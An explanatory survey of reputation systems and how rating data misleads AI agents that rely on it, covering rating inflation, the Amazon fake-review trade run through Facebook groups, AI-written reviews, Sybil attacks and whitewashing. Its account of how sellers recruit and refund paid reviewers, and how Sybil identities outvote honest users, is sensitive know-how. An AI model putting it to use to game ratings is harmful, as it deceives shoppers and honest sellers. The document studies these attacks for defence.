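# Reputation systems as a target for attack when AI agents rely on ratings

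## What a reputation system is and what a rating tells its reader

A reputation system collects reports about past dealings, combines them, and shows the result to people or programs deciding whom to deal with. The star average beside a product on Amazon and the feedback score beside a seller's name on eBay both come from such systems. These systems exist because online trade brings strangers together. A buyer who pays a stranger in advance can't visit a shop or ask a neighbour about the seller, but can read reports from earlier buyers.

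For most of their history, these scores were read by people, but AI agents now read them too. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task through a series of its own actions, such as searching, opening pages, comparing offers and sometimes paying. Often only the agent sees the rating, so it matters how informative the rating is, both when everyone is honest and when some people are not.

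### Three steps and four parties

*Reputation Systems* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2000) defines a reputation system as one that "collects, distributes, and aggregates feedback about participants' past behavior". *Survey on social reputation mechanisms* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2022) uses nearly the same wording. A reputation system involves four parties. The rater reports on a dealing, and the rated party is the seller, product, worker or program that the report concerns. The reader uses the result to make a choice. The operator runs the system and decides how each step works.

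On eBay around 2000, buyer and seller could each rate the other 1, 0 or −1 after a sale, with a short comment. eBay subtracted the negatives from the positives and showed the total next to the seller's screen name. Amazon showed an average instead. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studies an online labour market where employers score a worker on six dimensions and the operator weights each finished project by its dollar value. The single figure that any of these methods produces is the aggregate rating. It can differ from reader to reader. Werthenbach and Pouwelse describe BarterCast, a file-sharing scheme in which each participant computes its own score for every other participant from upload and download records.

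When a reputation system works, it gives strangers something to lose by behaving badly. A seller who will never meet the same buyer again has little reason to behave well unless later buyers can find out how the sale went. Without that information, buyers who cannot tell good sellers from bad ones offer everyone low prices, good sellers leave, and the market fills with poor goods, which the economist George Akerlof called "lemons".

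Each step also loses information. Many buyers never leave a rating, and unhappy ones may keep quiet for fear of retaliation. A total or an average doesn't show who gave the ratings or whether they came from cheap or expensive sales. A seller with a bad record can register again under a new name (whitewashing). Attackers target these steps when they post fake reviews, pose as many raters at once (a Sybil attack) or trade good ratings with other real sellers (collusion).

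A reader cannot assume that the platform publishing a rating wants it to be as informative as possible. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (2025) models a marketplace in which accuracy costs the platform money. Accurate ratings help buyers and good sellers there, but the platform has a standing incentive to be lenient and let ratings drift upward.

### Where an AI agent meets a rating

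An agent that reads a rating and acts on it is a relying agent. It may find the rating on an ordinary web page, where the platform's figure sits among text that the seller wrote. "Our best-selling model, loved by thousands" is a popularity claim that a seller can type for free. A person can usually tell the platform's rating from the seller's claim by the layout of the page, but an agent that receives the page as one long text may not have that layout.

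A shop may instead supply a data feed with a field for the average rating and perhaps one for the number of ratings, but no reviews. Or another language model may summarize the reviews for the agent, which adds a fourth lossy step to the three above. The rated party may also be software. An agent registry is a public directory of AI agents that may include ratings of them, so that one agent can pick another to do a job.

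### Evidence or ground truth

A reader who treats a 4.5-star rating as evidence that a seller is good asks how much more often good sellers get that rating than bad sellers do. The answer is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the seller is good after seeing the rating equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by this ratio. A reader who treats the rating as ground truth skips this calculation, assumes the seller is good, and buys.

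Suppose half the sellers in a market are good, and 80% of good sellers reach a score of 4.5 or more, compared with 20% of bad sellers. A good seller is then four times as likely as a bad one to have such a score (a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4). This changes even odds to 4 to 1, so the chance that a seller with such a score is good rises from 50% to 80%.

Without cheating, 80 of every 100 bad sellers fall short of the mark. If half of those 80 buy their way up to it, they join the 20 already there, and 60% of bad sellers reach the mark. The likelihood ratio drops to 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.33, and the chance that a seller who reaches the mark is good drops to 57%.

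| Bad sellers who would fall short and buy their way up | Good sellers at 4.5 or more | Bad sellers at 4.5 or more | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a high scorer is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| Half | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 57% |
| All | 80% | 100% | 0.8 | 44% |

In the last row, which is an extreme case, a high score is mild evidence against the seller, because the only sellers left below the line are honest ones who missed it. But even in the half-corrupted market of the middle row, a reader who takes the score as ground truth is wrong three times in seven, compared with one time in five in the honest market. The listing looks the same in both. The likelihood ratio depends on the whole population of sellers, so an agent can't determine it from one listing and has to get an estimate from elsewhere.

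An agent also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose it starts at even odds, sees a 4.6 average and a glowing summary of the reviews behind it, and treats them as two independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. It arrives at 16 to 1, or 94%. But the summary and the average come from the same raters, so the right answer is probably much closer to the 80% that one signal would give.

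A bad mark's value as a warning depends on how many other marks the seller has, and an average alone doesn't show that number. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) gives figures for eBay sales on one day in 1999. Among sellers with 5 to 20 positive marks and a clean record, 0.71% of sales led to a neutral or negative mark. Among sellers with equally short histories and exactly one earlier blemish, the figure was 2.50%, about three and a half times as high, though it rests on only 7 problem sales out of 280. For sellers with 500 or more positives, one blemish made no detectable difference.

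### How honest ratings go wrong

The example started from an honest market with a likelihood ratio of 4, which may be too high. Ratings mislead for several reasons even when no one attacks the system.

People choose whether to leave a rating. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020), in *The polarity of online reviews*, gathered over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and found most of them at the positive end of the scale, a few in the middle and some at the bottom. Customers with favourable opinions were much more likely to write a review than those with moderate or negative ones, according to Columbia Business School's account of the research, *Why online reviews are mainly positive*. The researchers advise shoppers to look at the number of reviews more than at the average, which is sensible as long as the reviews are real.

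Raters are also influenced by earlier ratings. *The Problem With Online Ratings*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes an experiment in which researchers gave some comments on a website a single positive vote at the start. Those comments were 30% more likely than untouched ones to reach a score of 10, on a site where the mean score was 1.9. The later voters were ordinary users with no stake in the result.

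Ratings can also inflate. In the labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied, employers' average rating of workers rose from 3.74 stars in early 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of contracts with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%. Better work could explain this rise, so the team looked for measures of satisfaction that were less likely to inflate. One was private feedback, which the platform collected from employers for a time and never showed to workers. Private scores fell while public scores for the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said in private that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more. The team also found signs of inflation in written reviews, where employers who called the work "terrible" gave 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. The team estimated that lower standards account for more than half of the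 rise in scores over a six-year period.

Their explanation is that employers dislike harming workers with bad marks. As high marks become more common, each low mark does more damage, so fewer employers give one. When the platform began publishing averages of the private scores, those scores started rising too, even though workers usually could not tell which employer had given which mark.

Rating inflation brings the likelihood ratio of a five-star mark closer to 1, which makes the mark less informative. Suppose half of all jobs go well and 85% of jobs get five stars. Even if every good job gets five stars, a five-star mark raises the probability that a job went well only from 50% to 59%, because 50 of every 85 such marks belong to good jobs. Most of the remaining information is in the rare low marks.

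A deeper problem is that raters may be unable to judge what the reader cares about. *Navigating by the stars* (De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) compared Amazon ratings for 1,272 products in 120 categories, including car seats, bike helmets and smoke alarms, with scores from Consumer Reports, a magazine that tests products. The two sets of scores agreed poorly, and the Amazon ratings did not predict resale prices either. In University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers' trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study* (2016), de Langhe put the chance that the higher-rated of two products also performs better in tests at 57%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. As evidence about which product is better, 57 to 43 is a likelihood ratio of about 1.33. The half-corrupted score in the invented example happens to have the same ratio, but ratings can be this weak without any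 cheating.

The marketing scholar Simonson, in *Imperfect Progress*, called the study's conclusions overstated and argued that user reviews often help consumers estimate quality. He also questioned whether objective performance is the right measure, but De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein defended it in *Star wars*. *How to split the good from the bad in online reviews*, in The Conversation, points out that reviews cover things laboratory tests leave out, such as looks and enjoyment. Simonson's objection to the measure seems strong for a lamp but weak for a smoke alarm. In the study, ratings also matched test scores better when a product had many of them. The finding about shoppers is harder to dismiss. They relied heavily on the average rating, and no less when it came from only a handful of ratings. Köcher and Köcher (2018), in *Should We Reach for the Stars?*, replicated the finding that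 consumers rely on ratings more than they should.

Price also affects ratings, so a reader who compares two averages is partly comparing prices. De Langhe and colleagues found that expensive products and premium brands got higher ratings than others of the same tested quality. Yet University of Colorado Boulder's *You're probably misreading online reviews. Here's why* (2025) reports that a high price raises expectations and so lowers ratings. Both findings may hold if a brand's prestige raises ratings across its whole range while a higher price for any one item disappoints its buyers.

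### What a reputation is still worth

Ratings can still be informative. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) built a model in which sellers are either high or low quality and buyers are more willing to report good experiences than bad ones. They fitted it to eBay records and a survey of online shoppers. In their simulations, 25 transactions, which produce about 17 ratings, were enough to identify a seller's quality correctly more than 95% of the time.

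That is far from 57%, probably because the ratings cover different things. A buyer can tell whether a parcel arrived on time and matched its description, but not how a bike helmet would do in a crash after using it for a month. The 95% figure also depends on every rating coming from a real buyer reporting a real experience.

Buyers pay for reputation as well. Earlier studies had compared prices across eBay sellers, but a seller with a better score may also write better listings or stock better goods. The 2006 study by Resnick and colleagues avoided this problem by having one co-author, the vintage postcard dealer John Swanson, sell matched goods under different accounts. His established eBay account had a net score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He opened seven new accounts with no history and assembled 200 pairs of postcard lots, matched by subject and value. A random device determined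 which lot in each pair he sold under the established account. He listed the two lots two weeks apart, in balanced order, and provided the same service from every account. The team discarded two pairs because Swanson had accidentally given the lots in each pair different starting prices, which left 198.

The established account sold 63% of its lots and the new ones 56%. Taking unsold lots into account, the team estimated that buyers would pay 8.1% more to the established name, roughly $1.20 on a lot at the median price of $14.99. The estimate only narrowly passes the usual test of significance (p = 0.044, one-sided). The team also could not rule out that some or all of the premium came from customers who remembered Swanson. Past buyers who had left him feedback made up 24% of the bidding on the established account's lots and 11% on the others. Still, the goods and the service were the same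 under all eight names, so any part of the premium that was due to the score would have gone to any seller with that score.

In a smaller follow-up, the team bought lots from three of the new accounts, left each account one or two negative comments, and then ran 35 more matched pairs against new accounts with clean records. The clean accounts sold 16 lots and the accounts with negatives sold 14, with no measurable difference in what buyers would pay. The sample was too small to rule out a small effect, but the team's main conjecture was that most buyers never clicked through to the comments and saw only the net score on the listing, which one or two negatives barely changed. Consistent with this, an earlier study by Cabral and Hortaçsu had found that the share of negatives affected prices only after eBay began to display that percentage in 2003. An agent can easily open the full feedback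 page, but if its data feed carries only the net score, it knows no more about the seller's record than a buyer who reads only the listing.

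## Fake reviews and the market for them

The accuracy that Hui and colleagues found for eBay ratings depends on real buyers describing their real experiences, a condition that fake reviews violate. A fake review is one that does not report the reviewer's honest experience, whether or not the reviewer made a purchase.

### What counts as fake

A seller may promise a real buyer a refund in return for a five-star review. Amazon labels the review a verified purchase because the buyer paid for the item and received it. But the buyer will post five stars whether the item is good or bad, or even without opening it. Good and bad products get such a review equally often, so its likelihood ratio is 1, which makes it fake. It is fake even if the buyer likes the item, because the buyer would have posted five stars anyway.

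A sincere review of a free product differs from a fake review, as long as the reviewer keeps the product whatever the verdict. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) makes the same distinction. Sellers pay for a fake review only if it is positive, and the reviewer hides the payment. The paper calls a review "incentivized" when the payment doesn't depend on the verdict and the reviewer usually discloses it. Such a review may still be biased upward, but it contains some information about the product.

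*Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) cites a UK government study that counts a review as fake if it doesn't reflect a genuine experience and is designed to mislead, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. A rival's invented complaint is fake, but a real customer's complaint isn't fake just because it is unfair or mistaken. Someone who used a product, chose the rating and had a language model write up the experience has posted an honest review.

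### Buying five stars on Facebook

Most research on fake reviews has had to guess which reviews are fake. Sherry He and colleagues instead studied the Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited paid reviewers. Between March and October 2020, they found about 23 such groups active each day. On average, a group had about 16,000 members and 568 new requests a day, though the same people often belonged to several groups.

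A seller posted a picture of a product and settled terms by private message. To avoid detection, the seller gave the reviewer search keywords instead of a link. The reviewer found the product on Amazon, bought it, ideally waited ten days, and then posted a five-star review with a long text and photos. The seller then refunded the price through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller also paid a commission, $6.24 on average.

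From October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants picked posts from these groups more or less at random and found the products on Amazon, about 1,500 in all. The team dated each campaign by the seller's first and last posts and tracked the products' ratings, sales rank and prices. For comparison, it also tracked the reviews of 2,714 competitors.

Few of the products were new or badly rated. Their median age was 156 days, and sellers recruited reviewers for only 94 of them during the product's first month on Amazon. They had a median of 45 reviews and an average rating of 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for competing products. Hardly any came from well-known brands. So an agent that avoids products with low scores or no history will still encounter many of these products.

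The cost of a fake review explains much of this trade. The seller refunds the price and sales tax and pays the PayPal fee, but gets the price back from Amazon minus a commission. What the seller really loses is the tax, the fees and the cost of making one unit. Let *m* be the gross margin as a share of the price, *t* the sales tax, *f* the PayPal fee and *c* Amazon's commission. Without an extra payment to the reviewer, the number of additional ordinary sales that pays for one fake review is

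(1 − *m* + *t* + *f* + *c*) / (*m* − *c*).

The price the reviewer pays and the refund the seller gives cancel out, which leaves the seller with the production cost, tax and fees. He and colleagues put the tax at 6.56%, the PayPal fee at 2.9% and the commission at 8%. At a selling price of $25, the seller of a product that costs $15 to make needs 2.4 extra sales per fake review to break even, compared with 8.1 for a product that costs $20 to make. If the product that is cheaper to make is also worse, its seller has more to gain from fake reviews. The calculation leaves out the risk of getting caught.

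After sellers began recruiting reviewers, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled, and their average rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5. Sales rose from around 16 units a week to roughly 20. But many sellers also cut prices and bought more advertising in the same weeks, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the reviews.

Amazon deleted reviews on an unusually large scale in mid-March 2020, which helped the team estimate the effect of recruiting reviewers. The sellers of 74 products had started recruiting around then and got little for their money. The team compared these products with 1,307 others whose sellers had recruited at other times. The others ended up with a sales-rank number about 31% lower, and a lower number means more sales. (The team writes 45.5%, which is the same gap measured from the lower number.) The gap disappeared when the team reran the comparison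 with false purge dates four weeks earlier or later. However, the group of 74 is small, and its products were older and had lower recent ratings, which the team tried to correct for by matching. The purge also fell in the first weeks of the pandemic, when shopping habits were changing fast. The direction of the effect seems reliable, but its size is less certain.

When sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, ratings and sales fell. Average ratings ended up lower than in the campaign's early weeks, and the share of one-star reviews rose. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when recruiting began, more than 20% of new ratings were one star two months after it ended. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that sellers of good new products buy a few reviews to get started. Some of the buyers who left one star may have been reacting more to the inflated score than to a terrible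 product, but the score had still misled them.

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on these products. The median delay before deletion was 53 days and the mean was over 100, while most campaigns lasted less than a month. The products kept their improved search positions for at least two months after recruiting stopped. Deleted reviews can therefore still influence an agent that considers only the top few results.

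The trade in fake reviews has survived legal bans, and brokers have kept pace with improvements in detection. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes sellers still soliciting five-star reviews through Facebook in exchange for free products or commissions. Specialized websites also coordinate people or bots to post them, and the practice extends to Google reviews of local businesses. Canada's Competition Bureau is investigating whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up, but has made no finding against the company.

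Nobody knows how large the problem is overall. The UK study that Meng and colleagues cite estimated that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party e-commerce platforms is likely fake. *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) cites an examination of 720 million Amazon reviews that classed around 42% as fake or unreliable. "Unreliable" is a much looser category than "fake", so the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

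### Who cheats, and against whom

He and colleagues also summarize two earlier studies that inferred cheating indirectly. Luca and Zervas (2016) used reviews caught by Yelp's filter as a proxy for fake ones. These were more common for restaurants that had low ratings, were independent or had more close competitors. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) compared reviews of the same hotels on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, and Expedia, where only customers could. They argued that independent hotels whose owners have just one property gain most from cheating, and their data were consistent with this. A chain has more to lose because a scandal at one hotel can hurt the rest.

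Both methods have weaknesses, since a filter catches only the reviews it recognizes as suspicious, and guests of the two travel sites may differ for reasons unrelated to fake reviews. Still, the absence of big brands from the Facebook groups is consistent with these findings. The low ratings on Yelp are harder to reconcile with the Amazon products' average of 4.4 stars, but earlier fake review campaigns may have raised those scores. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, estimate that fake reviews raised the ratings of such products by an average of 0.7 stars.

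Fake complaints about rivals should be rarer on Amazon than fake praise. To post one as a verified buyer, the attacker has to pay full price for the rival's product, and the customers it drives away may buy from any of a dozen other sellers instead of the attacker. Fake complaints cost almost nothing to post on sites that don't require a purchase.

### What fake reviews do to shoppers

To measure the harm, Akesson and colleagues built an online shop resembling Amazon and recruited a representative sample of 10,000 people in the UK. Each participant chose a category (dash-cams, headphones or cordless vacuum cleaners) and then one of five products at the same price. The British consumer organization Which? had rated one a "Best Buy", one a "Don't Buy" and the other three mediocre. Participants did not see these verdicts. They had a chance of receiving the product they picked, so they had a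 reason to choose well.

The team randomly assigned participants to six versions of the shop:

- informative reviews only
- the same reviews, with an inflated star rating for the Don't Buy product
- the inflated rating plus glowing fake texts
- the inflated rating plus clumsy fake texts, in which a reviewer might admit to taking payment
- the inflated rating and glowing texts plus an endorsement from the platform
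- all of that, under a warning that some reviews were fake, with tips for spotting them

The inflated stars alone raised the share of people choosing the Don't Buy product by 5.8 percentage points, a 55% increase. Glowing review texts added about 6 more points. The clumsy texts had similar effects, which suggests that shoppers may not notice even obvious fakes.

To estimate what these mistakes cost, the team gave another 1,000 people full and accurate information about the products and asked what they would pay for each. By that measure, inflated star ratings and glowing review texts together cost shoppers about 12 cents per dollar spent. The setting pushes this figure up because only the worst product had fake reviews, everyone had to choose something, and honest sellers could not respond by cutting prices.

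People who distrusted reviews lost 8 cents per dollar, compared with 13 for those who trusted them. Frequent online shoppers did worse than occasional ones. The warning cut purchases of the Don't Buy product by 23% and the welfare loss by 44%. But *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, reports that the warned shoppers moved to mediocre products and the share choosing the Best Buy did not change.

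Osborne, by contrast, writes that awareness campaigns do little against fake reviews. Both may be right, because the warning in the experiment appeared at the top of the search page while people were choosing, whereas shoppers have to remember a public campaign.

### Misinformation and mistrust

Gandhi and colleagues distinguish two ways fake reviews can hurt shoppers. With misinformation, a shopper believes an inflated score and may buy a bad product. With mistrust, a shopper who knows that fakes exist may doubt every high score and pass over a good product, even in a category where nobody cheats.

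In their model, a product's quality *q* is the probability that an ordinary buyer has a five-star experience. If a share *θ* of its reviews is fake, each review is positive with probability *θ* + (1 − *θ*)*q*. They estimate an average quality of 0.41 for products that buy reviews and 0.64 for those that don't. By this formula, a product of quality 0.41 has the same expected share of positive reviews as an unmanipulated product of quality 0.64 once 39% of its reviews are fake.

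To measure mistrust, the team showed 401 people real Amazon product pages with randomly varied ratings and review counts, and asked how likely each seller was to have bought reviews. The answers averaged 42% for sellers who had and 39% for sellers who hadn't. In a second survey of 100 people, the answers from those who opened the review texts averaged 35.2% and 34.8%, respectively.

The payment rule in the main survey could reward people for misreporting their beliefs. Someone who answered 40% earned 40 cents if the seller had bought reviews and 60 cents if not, so a person who believed the chance was 40% could expect to earn more by answering zero. The averages may therefore misstate what people believed. But anyone able to tell the two groups of sellers apart would have had good reason to answer differently for them, and respondents' answers barely differed between the groups.

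The team then fitted a demand model to Amazon data and simulated the market with misinformation, mistrust or both. The table shows the changes relative to a market with neither, after sellers have adjusted their prices.

| Simulated market | Consumer welfare | Platform revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews, trusting shoppers | −0.79% | +0.7% |
| No fake reviews, wary shoppers | +0.15% | −1.7% |
| Fake reviews, wary shoppers | −0.68% | −1.0% |

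Misinformation causes nearly all the harm. Mistrust helps shoppers slightly, because sellers who can't stand out through ratings have to compete on price. With prices held fixed, mistrust leaves shoppers 0.04% worse off. The team reports an average loss from fake reviews of $0.24 in one place and $0.15 in another, for products with a median price of about $24. That is around 1% of the price, far below the 12% in the shopping experiment. In the simulated market, most products don't have fake reviews, shoppers can choose not to buy, and honest sellers lower their prices.

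Part of the shoppers' relief comes at the expense of those honest sellers. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* reports, from a later version, that sellers who buy reviews sell 27.2% more units on average and honest sellers sell 4.4% fewer.

The platform earns most when fake reviews exist and shoppers believe them, and least when it removes fake reviews but shoppers don't notice and stay wary. The 2024 draft is inconsistent on whether Amazon gains overall. With fake reviews, revenue is slightly higher in the text but 1% lower in the simulation results above. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) conclude in *Misinformation and Mistrust* that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform.

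These results depend on shoppers updating their beliefs by Bayes' rule and knowing how quality is distributed among honest and cheating sellers. The simulations also take shoppers' beliefs from the survey instead of letting beliefs and cheating adjust to each other until both settle.

### When readers expect manipulation

Readers who know that sellers inflate their scores can subtract the inflation. Dellarocas (2006) showed in *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums* that whether the scores are still informative depends on which firms manipulate more, the good or the bad.

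Suppose honest reviews would give a good product 4.4 stars and a bad one 4.0. If fake reviews add 0.3 to both scores, the gap stays at 0.4, and a reader who knows about the inflation can subtract it without losing any information. If the good seller adds 0.4 and the bad one 0.1, the gap grows to 0.7, which makes the scores more informative because random noise is less likely to hide the difference. If only the bad seller adds 0.4, both products score 4.4, and no discount based on the score can separate them.

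In Dellarocas's model, better firms manipulate more when an extra unit of manipulation, after its cost, is worth more to them than to worse firms. He and colleagues explain that this can happen when demand rises more steeply at higher ratings, so that each extra tenth of a star brings in more customers than the one before. That is plausible where search results favour the highest scores.

Dellarocas also found that when honest opinions are precise enough, every type of firm and society as a whole would be better off if manipulation were impossible. Dellarocas calls the situation a "rat race", in which a firm that stops manipulating alone puts itself at a disadvantage. If readers subtract 0.3 stars from every firm's rating, they treat an honest 4.4 as a 4.1.

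The favourable condition seems not to hold on Amazon. The products in the Facebook groups collected one-star reviews once their campaigns ended, and Gandhi and colleagues estimate that they were much worse than honest sellers' products. Manipulation there brings the ratings of bad products closer to those of good ones. The theory may fit incentivized reviews better. Gandhi and colleagues cite a study of the Chinese marketplace Taobao by Li, Tadelis and Zhou (2020), in which it was high-quality sellers who chose to offer rewards for reviews.

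Discounting has another limit. Knapp (2026), in *Fake reviews and naive consumers*, models a market in which some readers take every review at face value and others allow for fakes. On seeing a review, an aware reader's estimate of quality is

Pr(fake) × average quality + (1 − Pr(fake)) × the quality the review states.

Suppose a review states a quality of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average quality is 0.5, and there is a 40% chance that the review is fake. The aware reader allows for that chance and estimates the quality at 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74, while the naive reader accepts 0.9. Both would have estimated 0.5 without the review, so even if it is fake, it has moved the aware reader almost halfway from 0.5 to 1.

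As more readers become aware of fake reviews, the fake reviewer in Knapp's model writes less extravagant ones, which blend in with a wider range of real reviews. This helps the remaining naive readers, because the lies are smaller, but hurts readers who were already aware, because they can learn less from any review. The model assumes that the fake reviewer cares only about making the sale, and it leaves out prices, which is where Gandhi and colleagues found the benefit of mistrust.

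### Reviews written by AI

Sellers no longer need a person to write convincing fake reviews. Meng and colleagues tested whether people could tell real product reviews from ones generated by language models. People were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. Language models did as badly or worse on the same task.

People and models made different mistakes. People were too suspicious of positive reviews and especially likely to misjudge fake negative ones. The models relied on superficial features such as length and tended to classify most reviews as real. An agent with that tendency would accept most fake reviews. Newer models may detect fakes better, but people can also use them to write fakes.

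Trained detectors have a mixed record. Meng and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Salminen and others in which people struggled to detect fake reviews but a model trained to do so did well. They also cite work suggesting that detectors may fail when the model that wrote the text is unknown.

Even a perfect detector of AI text would be poor at detecting fake reviews, because it would flag customers who used a chatbot to edit an honest review and miss buyers who wrote a five-star review by hand in exchange for a refund. In Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews?*, Hollenbeck points out that paid reviewers have a strong financial incentive to write reviews that get past Amazon's filter.

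It may be more useful to look at what else a reviewer has reviewed. Sellers in the Facebook groups draw on a limited pool of people, so their products share unusually many reviewers. Gandhi and colleagues looked for products likely to have bought reviews, using a classifier that was based partly on this pattern and was 86% accurate. They then labelled anyone who had given five stars to several of those products as a fake reviewer. On average, these people had written 47% of the five-star reviews on products known to buy them, but only 0.6% of the reviews on honest products. Part of that gap follows from how the team defined a fake reviewer. The method also needed data on 368,386 reviewers, which an agent reading a single product page would not have, although a platform would.

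## Sybil attacks and collusion among raters

A score that adds up or averages ratings treats each one as an independent report. Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many raters, and collusion among separate people both exploit this. Overlap in reviewers between products helps researchers find bought reviews, and it also shows that those reviews are not independent evidence.

Suppose a positive review from an independent buyer is 1.5 times as likely for a good seller as for a bad one. Ten such reviews have a combined likelihood ratio of about 58, which raises the chance that the seller is good from 50% to 98%. If the seller wrote nine of the ten, those nine would have appeared whether the seller was good or bad, so only the tenth is evidence and the chance is 60%. The chance is also 60% if nine friends of the seller wrote those reviews as a favour.

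A limit of one account per person cuts the seller's own reviews from nine to at most one, but it does not affect the nine friends, because each is a real person with a single account. To remove their reviews, the operator has to find out why they gave their ratings, which is much harder than finding out who they are.

An attacker may need far fewer fake accounts than the platform has users. Mohaisen and Kim (2013) note in *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* that in realistic recommendation systems no more than about 1% of users vote on any one item. On a site with 100,000 honest users, that is at most 1,000 votes, so 1,001 fake accounts can outvote the honest users.

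### Why a network cannot count its members

The term "Sybil attack" comes from *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) and alludes to a book about a woman with multiple personalities. Douceur wrote about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers store files or run calculations for one another without a central server. These networks give the same job to several computers for protection, which is useless if one attacker owns them all. Douceur asked how a computer can determine, from messages alone, that two remote identities belong to different parties.

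A reputation system can trust an agency to vouch for identities, test the identities itself, or let identities it has already accepted vouch for new ones. Douceur proved four results about systems without such an agency.

A test of whether identities belong to different parties must require something that one party could not do for two identities at once, such as solving a computational puzzle within a time limit. But the weakest honest participant must be able to pass it too, so an attacker with 1,000 times that participant's computing power can solve 1,000 puzzles within the limit and pass as 1,000 parties. The tests must also take place at the same time, or the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another on the same machine and add identities without limit.

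A system is also vulnerable if its members accept any newcomer for whom *q* accepted identities vouch. A group of attackers that holds *q* accepted identities can vouch for as many new ones as it likes. If honest members run their tests at different times, even an attacker with one weak computer can show a different identity to each group of *q* members, which then vouches for it. With 10,000 honest members and a *q* of 50, the attacker gains 200 identities.

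Extra identities weaken any safeguard that relies on most participants being honest. If a system can tolerate a third of its identities being bad, and each bad party uses ten identities, the system can tolerate only one bad party for every thirty identities.

Douceur's model favors the defenders by assuming that every message arrives and nobody can break the encryption. Even so, defenders can stop a Sybil attack only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all identities at the same time, and a newcomer needs more parties to vouch for it than there are bad parties in the whole system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for any large network.

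Amazon and eBay are central authorities that could check every rater's identity, so Douceur's argument does not show that they must fail. But many systems rely on identifiers that someone else issues, such as internet addresses, and their security then depends on how hard those identifiers are to get. Douceur warns that a change made elsewhere for unrelated reasons can remove this protection, as when a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses undermined a storage system that used addresses to tell computers apart.

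Simple checks are also easy to get around. As Mohaisen and Kim explain, an attacker who controls a network of hijacked computers has network addresses in many places and plenty of computing power to solve puzzles. Image tests meant to prove that a user is human don't help much, because the attacker can show them to visitors of another website, who solve them to get in.

### Starting again under a new name

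When new identities are free, a seller with a bad record can abandon the old identity and return as a newcomer, which is called whitewashing. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) analyzes how this harms everyone else.

In their model, random pairs of players meet each period, and each player either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gains 1. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gains 2, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can look up the full history of any name. At the end of each period, a share *α* of the players leave and newcomers replace them.

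The threat of one period of punishment is enough to keep everyone honest when players cannot change names. A player who can change names can cheat, take a new one and enjoy the trust that others give to newcomers. In theory, everyone could prevent this by agreeing to stop cooperating forever after a single act of cheating, but then one malicious player or one accidental error would destroy the whole market.

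A sturdier arrangement makes newcomers "pay their dues". Established players cooperate with one another but sometimes cheat newcomers, who put up with it. The dues have to be just high enough that a player gains nothing by cheating and returning under a new name. Cheating gains a player 1 today, so returning as a newcomer tomorrow must reduce the player's average payoff by at least 1, after allowing for the chance that the player would have left anyway. When 10% of players leave each period, established players need to cheat about 58% of the newcomers they meet.

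Each time this happens, the newcomer ends up 2 worse off than under cooperation and the established player 1 better off, so 1 is lost. The average gain per player and period falls from 1 to

1 − *α* / (2 − *α*),

which is a loss of about 5% when *α* is 10% and 11% when it is 20%. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better. Honest newcomers pay most of this cost although they have done nothing wrong, because nobody can tell them from cheats who have changed their names.

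The dues take different forms in practice. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who shipped immediately to established buyers but waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear. When people traded cards for the game Magic by post, the trader without a reputation had to send first. The lower prices that John Swanson's new eBay accounts fetched also look like dues.

Distrust can also drive newcomers away. The paper quotes a report about an online support group for parents of premature babies, where a girl who said she was 15 had deceived some 400 members for months. The group began to verify that new members were parents, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

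An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter rich players can keep poor ones out. Suppose players stay ten periods on average, so a lifetime of cooperation is worth about 10, and a payment burdens a rich player only a hundredth as much as a poor player. The fee would have to exceed about 111 to stop rich players from cheating and returning under new names, and no poor player would pay that much to gain 10.

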